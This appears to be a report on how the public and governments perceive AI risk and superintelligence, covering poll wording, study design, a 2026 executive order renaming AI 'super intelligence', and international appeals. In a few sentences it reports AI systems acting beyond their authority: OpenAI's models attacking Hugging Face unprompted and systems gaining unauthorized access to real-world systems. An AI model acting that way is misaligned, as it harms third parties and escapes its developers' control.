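The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The products in brackets measure how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the rise, so detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many people.

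The total depends on what the researchers want to know:

| Question | People in each of the four groups | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link raise support by 5 points, averaged over both speakers? | 780 | 3,120 |
| Does it do so for each speaker separately? | 1,560 | 6,240 |
| Does its effect differ by 5 points between the speakers? | about 3,130 | about 12,500 |

The last question needs so many people because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. Most studies so far are far too small for effects of this size. With 97 people in each of two groups, a difference would have to be about 20 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 25 people per text, as in Wilson's pilot, it would have to be about 40 points. With 4,800 people in four groups, as in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment, a difference of about 6 points would be enough.

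#### What to measure

Participants should first answer separate questions on each of the three readings and on the arrival claim, to show whether they came to believe what the sentence states or something else. The answers would also show whether many people assume a link to today's chatbots without reading about one, which seems likely. If so, the added sentence could have little effect even if the belief itself matters a great deal. A further group could read that superintelligence would need methods nobody has invented yet, which would widen the contrast but require about 1,560 more participants. Since experts dispute both statements, the text should present them as the speaker's opinion, and the researchers should explain this to participants at the end.

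To test whether messages about future risks distract people from present harms, researchers should have participants divide a fixed budget between the two. To measure the will to act, they could offer a real petition or a ready-made letter to a legislator and count how many people sign or send it. They should also ask how much participants trust the speaker, and repeat the main questions a month later, because none of the studies followed people beyond a single session.

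If the link made people more worried and more likely to expect superintelligence to come from today's methods, but didn't change their other beliefs, they would simply have accepted the speaker's claim. If it also led more of them to say that superintelligence already exists, the sentence would spread both its warning and a false belief it doesn't contain.

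## What surveys show about public belief and priorities

Polls about AI measure three things that are easy to confuse: how likely people think an outcome such as superintelligence or catastrophe is (belief), how much it troubles them (worry), and how high they rank the issue (salience). Many more Americans expect AI to end humanity than treat AI as a leading political issue.

### Belief, worry and salience

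The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) gives the clearest example of the gap between public belief and priorities. The magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters in the United States between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

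Voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to name it as a top issue. If 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI highly, about 2% expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. The remaining 4% who ranked AI highly came from the 73% who did not expect extinction, and made up between 5% and 6% of that group. Both shares are approximate because of rounding.

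The headline's "don't care" claims more than these two figures support, because neither measures worry. A voter who dreads extinction may still name prices and health care when allowed only two answers. Salience questions force this kind of choice. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), for example, voters picked the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. The average issue in such a question gets 12.5%, so an issue can worry most of the country and still score in single figures.

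Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger of AI stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. An October 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans fits this explanation. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.6% rated AI as highly risky for society, but only 24.1% rated it as highly risky for themselves. The difference also suggests that many of the 48.6% were not thinking about human extinction, since that would affect them too.

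People worry about disasters they consider unlikely, so more people can worry that AI will cause human extinction than expect it to. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. In a follow-up poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction each worried more people than AI did. YouGov later asked about any technology ending the human race, and 41% were concerned, compared with 84% for technology's effect on misinformation and 83% for its effect on privacy.

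The share of people reported as worried about AI also depends on which answers are counted, and more than one cutoff is defensible. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 41% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI dominating humans. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the share to 69%.

### How wording moves the numbers

Seven months before The Argument's poll, YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". That is nearly twice the figure in The Argument's poll, which The Argument paraphrases as asking whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI.

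Wording and context are more plausible causes of the 26-point gap than chance, population differences or a real change in belief. Chance would account for only a few points in samples of this size. One poll covered registered voters and the other all adults, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. It is also unlikely that belief halved in seven months when other polls found attitudes to AI holding steady or getting worse.

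"Destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct". Someone who thinks AI will ruin human relationships or culture could agree that it will destroy humanity without expecting anybody to die. The answer "somewhat likely" is also vague, and people may choose it for anything they consider possible.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The full results, Yahoo/YouGov (2025), show that everyone had answered at least ten questions about AI before reaching the one about destroying humanity. The earlier questions included whether they saw too much AI-made content (59% did), whether such content had ever fooled them, and whether they could imagine a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. By then, some people may have felt gloomier about AI than when they started.

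Another YouGov survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), produced an even lower figure. In August 2025, 1,128 adult citizens chose up to three causes they thought most likely to bring about human extinction. Only 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. This question measures how AI ranks among dangers, so the 16% would not include a person who thought AI somewhat likely to cause extinction but considered three other causes more likely.

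| What people had to judge | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether "AI will destroy humanity" | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| How concerned they were that AI might end the human race | YouGov, 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Which causes of extinction were likeliest, choosing up to three | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% chose robots or AI |
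| Which issues mattered most to them, choosing two | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% chose AI |

The two 2025 polls are the best evidence that the form of the question matters, because YouGov ran both online, only ten weeks apart. A campaigner could cite YouGov to say that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, and a sceptic could cite it to say that only one in six consider AI a leading threat.

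Other survey questions use a different threshold of likelihood. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons on 10 September 2026 whether this possibility was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who put the chance at 5% could reasonably call it realistic but not likely.

### Questions about superintelligence itself

Pollsters can ask about superintelligence without using the word. The Yahoo poll included five statements about AI's future, and Android Central gives the share of Americans who considered each one somewhat or very likely:

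| Statement | Somewhat or very likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task that a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can no longer control it | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but "will never surpass human intelligence" | 61% |
| AI will become so advanced that it helps to solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

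The statement about doing any intellectual task is close to a definition of AGI, and the one about never surpassing human intelligence rules out superintelligence. Someone could consistently accept both by expecting AI to match human intelligence but not exceed it. It is harder to reconcile "never surpass human intelligence" with AI so intellectually advanced that nobody can control it. Yet the shares of people who rated these two statements likely, 61% and 63%, add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have rated both likely if everyone rated all five statements.

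Each of the five statements got between 53% and 64%, although some are hopeful, some are frightening and one contradicts the spirit of the others. Some people who take surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and a similar habit may have raised all of these figures. The poll therefore can't settle whether most Americans expect superintelligence. A writer could make the public look sceptical of the precursor claim by quoting only the 61%, or convinced of it by quoting only the 63%.

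The statements also don't define "human intelligence". AI that beats an average person at most mental work has surpassed it in one sense without being superintelligent. None of the statements has a date, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2300. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans how likely AI was to exceed human-level intelligence. It also asked about the chance of extinction within 10 years and within 50, which at least separates a near danger from a distant one.

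Campaign groups, as well as media companies such as Yahoo, pay for polls on this subject. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, covering the risks, timing and governance of advanced AI. Interviews ended on 5 October 2025, 17 days before the institute published its call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The sponsor of a poll decides what to ask and when to publish, though its interest in the subject does not make the answers false.

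That survey's stated margin of error, 2.2 points, is also too small. It comes from the standard formula for a simple random sample of 2,000, with no allowance for weighting. YouGov did allow for weighting in its August 2025 poll and reported a margin of 3.8 points, where the same formula would have given 2.9.

### What people have in mind when they answer

For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it. Because "AI" could call to mind a chatbot, a self-driving car or a robot from a film, both surveys first defined it as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions, with examples such as Siri, Alexa and the systems in self-driving cars. The study therefore does not show what people picture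 when they are given no definition.

The study shows that opinion can change while the definition of AI stays the same. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share preferring that humans alone make the decision rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations that participants considered. The researchers wrote their definition before ChatGPT existed, so one explanation is that people applied their impressions of chatbots to other kinds of AI. But ChatGPT's launch was not the only change in those 17 months, and the study had no comparison group unaffected by the AI boom.

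In the American survey by Eom and colleagues, participants read separate definitions of AI and of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The definition of AI mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition and military uses, and stated that some systems can work without human supervision. After reading the definitions, 48.6% rated AI as highly risky for society, compared with 40.3% for generative AI. Some of the gap could come from the answer options, which the report's tables label differently for the two questions. Even so, the chatbots that people use seem to alarm them less than AI in general, which is a difficulty for anyone trying to persuade them that chatbots lead to something far more dangerous.

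The same survey includes a rare question about what current systems can do on their own. Asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 41.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed and 33.3% disagreed. Those who agreed would probably have been surprised the following summer, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Their belief would also give them reason to doubt that AI could take over AI research.

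Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 US adults in March and April 2026. The firm concluded that Americans use AI and see its potential but that concern is widespread. Spoken answers are better than fixed options for learning what people picture when they think of AI, since nobody has suggested a killer robot or a chatbot to them first. But the results depend more on the analyst, who has to sort more than a thousand free-form replies into categories.

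#### A question that events had overtaken

On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans about problems that "the best human mathematicians can't" solve. The question was about the future, but AI had already been solving such problems for months. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the change to mid-May, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

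In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which settled a question Gowers considered one of the most important open questions in group theory, the study of symmetry (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026). On 20 November, the day before YouGov's question, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He published a formal proof of 17 million lines the same day (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026).

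In YouGov's question, "can't" may mean either that people have so far failed to solve a problem or that they never could. A "no" could therefore come from someone who had missed the news, or from someone who had followed it closely and thought that mathematicians would have solved these problems eventually. To test knowledge, a pollster would have to ask whether AI has already solved a problem that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

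Even a correct answer would not require anyone to accept the arrival claim, that superintelligence already exists. Gowers, a leading mathematician, called the August results extraordinarily impressive but did not think that AI was better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. He reasoned that if it were, its speed would have let it produce many more results.

Most people judge AI by ordinary work. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still rated AI as worse than people at every task included in both its 2023 and 2026 surveys, such as driving and giving medical or financial advice. The gap had narrowed, mainly because more people now thought AI was about as good. These ratings are indirect evidence that most of the public is not convinced that superintelligence has arrived, since a superintelligent AI would not give worse financial advice than a person.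 They also show how far impressions of AI can lag behind its best results, although AI that proves theorems may still be poor at driving.

### Trends up to the autumn of 2026

Pollsters learn more about changes in opinion by repeating a question than by comparing different ones. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned or more excited, and Gallup tracks whether they think AI does more harm than good. Both also ask about jobs, as does Quinnipiac University (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys taken four months apart; 1,241 people took part in both.

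| View | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022), 52% (summer 2023), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) |
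| AI will mean fewer jobs (Pew Research Center) | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs (Quinnipiac University) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 48.9% (February–March 2026) | 60.6% (June–July 2026) |

In Pew's surveys, general concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Prominent warnings of extinction, including the Center for AI Safety's statement, appeared in those months, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time, and the surveys cannot separate the effects of the two. Concern has stayed within two points of its 2023 level in the three years since, despite further warnings and rapid progress in AI.

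Expectations about jobs have become more pessimistic in all three series. Opposition to data centres has risen fastest, by nearly 12 points in four months, while the same people's view of AI's overall impact hardly changed. This fits Jain's explanation, because people can see a data centre and object to it at a planning meeting. It also suggests that public anger about AI can grow even if people's beliefs about its long-term future don't change.

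Individual answers are less stable than the averages. The correlation between people's expectations of AI's impact in the two Annenberg surveys was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Some respondents must have changed their minds in opposite directions, or had no firm view and came up with one each time.

None of these series runs past September 2026, when Jacob Coxon posted his resignation thread and Amodei called for a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), published on 8 October, reports a later poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of Americans held that view. A single poll cannot show a change, and Pew and Gallup asked about different things, so these polls cannot show whether the September warnings shifted public opinion.

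Asking the same question before and after the month might still have missed the effect. With 1,000 people in each survey and answers near 50%, a difference of less than about 4.4 points could easily be chance, and weighting like Annenberg's would raise that threshold to nearly 6. The surveys would also have to be close together in time. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), from 5 November, returned to a subject the company had covered in June 2025, but there were 17 months of other news between the two. Any rise could be due as much to the Hugging Face attack or the midterm election campaign as to the thread.

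### What people want governments to do

Support for regulating AI is much more common than belief in catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% of Americans, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8% thought it had done too much. If 27% of Americans think extinction likely, as in The Argument's poll, then at least 41% want more regulation without thinking extinction likely, even if everyone in the 27% wants it too. This estimate is rough because the two polls used different samples, but it is consistent with the focus groups in which people backed AI rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

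The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. The institute also varied the wording to see whether these preferences held. Its website summary, *The AI Safety Majority*, reports that 70% wanted states to keep some authority over AI and 16% would bar them from regulating it. The institute works on the risks of advanced AI and has an interest in finding a "safety majority", but Annenberg's result, which comes from a university, is consistent with these findings.

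People can support every protection a pollster offers without having to give anything up. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment that made 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States choose. Participants read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating it. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

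Safety had the largest effect, with proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. That is about 56% against 44%, since the average proposal wins half the time. Preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety was clear, but many people still chose proposals that put innovation first when the other features appealed to them more.

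The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too weak to be statistically significant. Countries differed more on the other features. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between companies and government. People in China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the least keen on international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. A campaign for a worldwide agreement on superintelligence would therefore start with less public support in the two countries whose participation matters most.

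None of the proposals mentioned superintelligence, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked about uses of AI that already exist or are close to existing. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. The researchers randomised the proposals but not people's views of the risk, so they could not tell whether a campaigner who raised the perceived risk would also raise support for strict rules. Someone who is cautious about most new technology may both see AI as dangerous and want strict rules for it.

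## The US government's decision to call existing AI "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the name "AI" and call the same technology "super intelligence", or SI. The order did not change the technology's legal definition, but it gave existing systems, including quite simple ones, a name that researchers had long used for a hypothetical machine more capable than any of these systems.

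### From online polls to an executive order

Trump had wanted a new name for AI for more than a year. At an AI summit in July 2025, he said "I can't stand it" about the word "artificial" and asked for a change without proposing a replacement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*.

He returned to the idea in September 2026, less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread and amid protests over data centres. On Saturday 19 September he called the name "artificial intelligence" "inaccurate" and held a poll on his social network, Truth Social. One option used the word "supreme", which angered some of his religious followers, and he changed the poll on Sunday, Raw Story reported in *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026). Sunday's options were "superior" and "extreme" intelligence, according to El Universal's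 *Trump mantiene encuesta sobre cambio de nombre de "inteligencia artificial"* (2026).

"Superior intelligence" won at least one of these polls, but Trump chose "super intelligence". Walker (2026), in *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"*, reports that Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". He said that all United States documents, and he hoped the world's, would now use "super" instead. In the same speech he likened warnings that AI will kill everyone to warnings about climate change, which he considers a hoax, and said the United States would encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in". Walker could not establish whether Trump meant to refer to the existing concept of superintelligence, and the White House did not immediately answer the question.

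In a further poll, "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, places this vote after the speech, so it probably confirmed a decision Trump had already made. The voters were Trump's followers who chose to take part, so the result does not show what the wider public prefers.

### What the order requires

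Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), a week after the speech and on the same day as an accord with AI companies (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, sets out the order's terms. Agencies must use the new name in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording unless they are amended separately.

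The order takes its definition of super intelligence from the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 (U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). That definition covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives set by people. It sets no minimum level of ability, so it includes a program that recommends films, or a spam filter, which predicts which messages are junk and moves them out of the inbox.

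This definition may be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to submit legislative language for a federal definition of super intelligence, along with any changes to how existing statutes refer to AI. In its alert, Wiley expects the proposal to affect several laws, including those that authorise federal AI research and the voluntary AI standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

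The 60-day deadline passed on about 28 November, and no draft appears to have become public by early December. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published on 6 December, still gives the borrowed definition and mentions no replacement. Kratsios may have met the deadline by submitting the text privately. Until a definition is made public, nobody outside the government can know whether it will set a standard of ability that today's systems might fail.

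### What the new name does to the precursor claim

Someone who follows the order can no longer state the precursor claim in its usual form. "Today's AI leads to superintelligence" becomes "Today's super intelligence leads to superintelligence", which sounds empty or confused. They have to use another term for the future system or describe it at length.

The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", which suggests something the country does not yet have. Further down, it describes a July 2025 order as speeding up permits for "the data centers that power Super Intelligence", which suggests something already running. Both lines make sense if "Super Intelligence" just means AI and the race is for leadership in it. But a visitor who knows the older meaning could reasonably read the opening line as a national commitment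 to build a machine more intelligent than any person.

Trump's promise at the UN to encourage super intelligence could likewise mean either an ordinary policy of supporting the AI industry or support for building what campaigners want to prohibit.

Calling existing AI "super intelligence" may weaken warnings about superintelligence more than promises about it. People who know the word only from federal websites may be puzzled by Geoffrey Hinton's warning that superintelligence is close, because those sites describe it as already helping schoolchildren and scientists. They may even conclude that the danger has already arrived and is mild. No study has measured how many people reason this way, but if many do, the name has weakened the warning without anyone having to argue against it.

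Spelling does little to distinguish the government's term from the industry's. Giella notes that the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, whereas Trump uses two capitalised words. The two spellings sound the same in speech, and writers already ignore the difference. The headline of Giella's article calls the change a "superintelligence rebrand", and the summary of Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, written for privacy professionals, also gives the government's new term as one word.

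Some speakers now describe what they mean by superintelligence. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who recently warned of superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". This description is clear even to someone who thinks superintelligence already exists. But it sets a much higher standard than Bostrom's, so a warning phrased this way would not cover a machine that was only far better than the best people.

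### One sentence, three meanings

The proposal "Congress should ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe" would prohibit current products, including spam filters, if "superintelligence" had the order's meaning. Under the older meaning, it would prohibit only a machine that does not exist.

The day after the UN speech, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to outlaw superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines it as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people is closer to what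 most researchers call AGI, which makes the first definition broader than Bostrom's, though it is still far narrower than the order's.

| System | Far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work | The executive order | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Today's best chatbots | Allowed | Banned | Disputable |
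| Future AI that only matches people at most intellectual work | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Future AI that far surpasses everyone | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Whether the chatbots qualify as "super intelligence" is disputable because they match or beat people at a broad range of tasks but fall short at many others. A court would have to decide how broad the range must be.

A court would know which definition to use, because Sanders and Casar wrote their own and an executive order cannot override a statute. The greater risk is to public debate, where people hear "ban superintelligence" without the definitions. An opponent of the bill could accurately quote the government's usage and say that Sanders wants to ban the technology behind everybody's phone. The law itself could also become ambiguous if Congress passed both a ban like this and a definition from Kratsios that covered existing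 AI. Federal law would then use nearly identical terms for a prohibited machine and a technology that the government promotes.

Polls have no court to settle what their words mean. Suppose that 60% of Americans would ban the hypothetical machine, and 20% would ban all existing AI. If everyone understands "superintelligence" in the older sense, a poll on banning it finds 60% in favour. If a quarter of people have picked up the government's sense, it finds

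0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

Support has fallen by ten points, although respondents have changed only how they understand one word. A pollster can prevent this by defining the term in the question, as the better surveys already do for AI. But many earlier questions didn't define it, so comparing their answers with those from after September 2026 adds the risk of mistaking a change in the word's meaning for a change in opinion.

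### The case for the name, and the objections

In passages of the order that Giella quotes, the White House justifies the change by saying that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, and that frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds, in Stanciuc's summary, that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. That name comes from a 1955 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

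The two complaints about the word "artificial" are reasons to drop it, but they would support "machine intelligence" equally well and don't show that the technology is "super". The complaint about copying has some merit, since AI had no human proofs to copy when it settled long-open conjectures in 2026. Trump's complaint that "artificial" sounds fake is also fair, since the word can mean either "made by people" or "not genuine".

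The comparison with what people once envisioned is weaker, because today's systems have yet to match the ultraintelligent machine that I. J. Good described only ten years after McCarthy's proposal.

Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, defended the name to Newsweek on different grounds. He said that it does not create a new technological revolution but "acknowledges the direction of the one already underway". He thus uses the claim that current AI is a precursor of superintelligence to justify a name that implies superintelligence has arrived. The order similarly states that as capabilities continue to improve, they "increasingly represent" a new era of super intelligence. Even if both are right about the direction, people do not normally name a thing after what they expect it to become. Zidkia also defines superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds across virtually every field, which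 current systems do not do.

Croxton (2026) objects in *'Super Intelligence'* that the president's new name is "an existing term of art". Terrill reported the criticism that the name is more aspirational than accurate. That criticism applies even to the best current models, and much more strongly to everything else the order covers. The White House justified the name by citing the achievements of frontier systems, but applied it to all AI by borrowing the legal definition. That definition predates ChatGPT and was not written with such achievements in mind.

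Lawyers raise the more practical problem of inconsistent terminology. Dickey points out that organisations will see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies continue to use "AI". The two terms may refer to the same systems in one setting and not in another. The Wiley alert adds that federal terminology could diverge from international standards. Any new name would create such problems, which take time and money to deal with, but a neutral one would not also have conflicted with the established idea of superintelligence.

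Trump dismisses most warnings about AI, but he has sometimes used the new name cautiously. On 4 December he said that the technology was "indeed super", but that "sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### Whether the name has caught on

The executive branch has mostly complied, according to Giella, though it often uses both the old and new terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. NIST has said it is updating its communications, according to the Wiley alert. The White House has a page headed *Lead the World in SI*, though the menu on its fact sheet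 about the renaming listed "Lead the World in AI". New bodies have used the new term from the start, including the "Super Intelligence Force" reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The president calls users of the old term "the enemy", so people's compliance is weak evidence of what they believe. Outside the executive branch, some officials have openly refused to adopt the new term. The day after Trump signed his order, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one that keeps "artificial intelligence" in state documents. On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. He made an exception for a frontier model "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu cannot guarantee this alone, but his exception preserves the older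 meaning of "super intelligence", or something near it.

Official documents show which name agencies use, but the effect on public understanding depends on what readers take from them. Search counts for the two names, which anyone can compare, would measure interest at best. A person who types "super intelligence" may be looking for the order, Bostrom's book or a job at Meta, and a surge after a presidential speech may consist mostly of people asking what he meant. Someone who has fully adopted the new name has no particular reason to search for it. Comparing totals also favors "AI", since many searches containing it are for products with those letters in their names.

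An experiment would be more informative, and the order makes one unusually easy to design. The legal definition is the same under both names, so researchers could give two randomly chosen groups the same federal notice, with "AI" in one version and "SI" in the other, and then ask both groups what the system can do and whether superintelligence already exists. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording hardly changed people's views of AI, which is a reason to expect a small effect. But their packets explained how the technology worked, and most people who see "SI" on a government website will get no explanation.

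## What governments did after warnings about superintelligence

Bursts of government activity have twice followed prominent warnings about superintelligence, first in 2023 and again in the autumn of 2026. In the second burst, officials mostly justified their actions by what existing AI agents had already done. The clearest exception was Britain, whose prime minister relied on the research reading of the precursor claim, that AI will soon build its own successors. There is little sign that legislators neglected AI's present harms in the meantime.

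### The first wave and its decline

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". No major laboratory stopped. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

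Governments reacted within months. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July. China warned there against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

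In Britain, there is evidence besides timing that the warnings influenced the government. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in a speech the week before the summit, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet.

Much of this attention had faded by 2025. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. That month Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute survived, and in 2026 another prime minister took his main argument from it.

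### The call for control and the Security Council

Some speakers at a Security Council debate in September 2025 called AI a possible existential threat. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, they meant its misuse or weaponisation, especially by armed forces. A year later, diplomats were discussing AI systems that disobey their developers.

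On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal that 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by the time it appeared (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives two reasons for acting. The first is that present systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". For the second, which links present systems to future ones, it cites leading scientists and executives who warn that "the pace of development could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks".

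The leaders mention warnings in the second reason, which is direct evidence that the warnings reached these governments. But the text does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and someone who thought superintelligence was impossible could have signed it.

The appeal is also milder than some reports of it. The leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" as part of safety protocols that companies would develop, and they asked UN members only to "explore creating an international institution". This institution could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) nonetheless describes the leaders as urging binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China signed, and Britain and France were not among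 the signatories at the launch.

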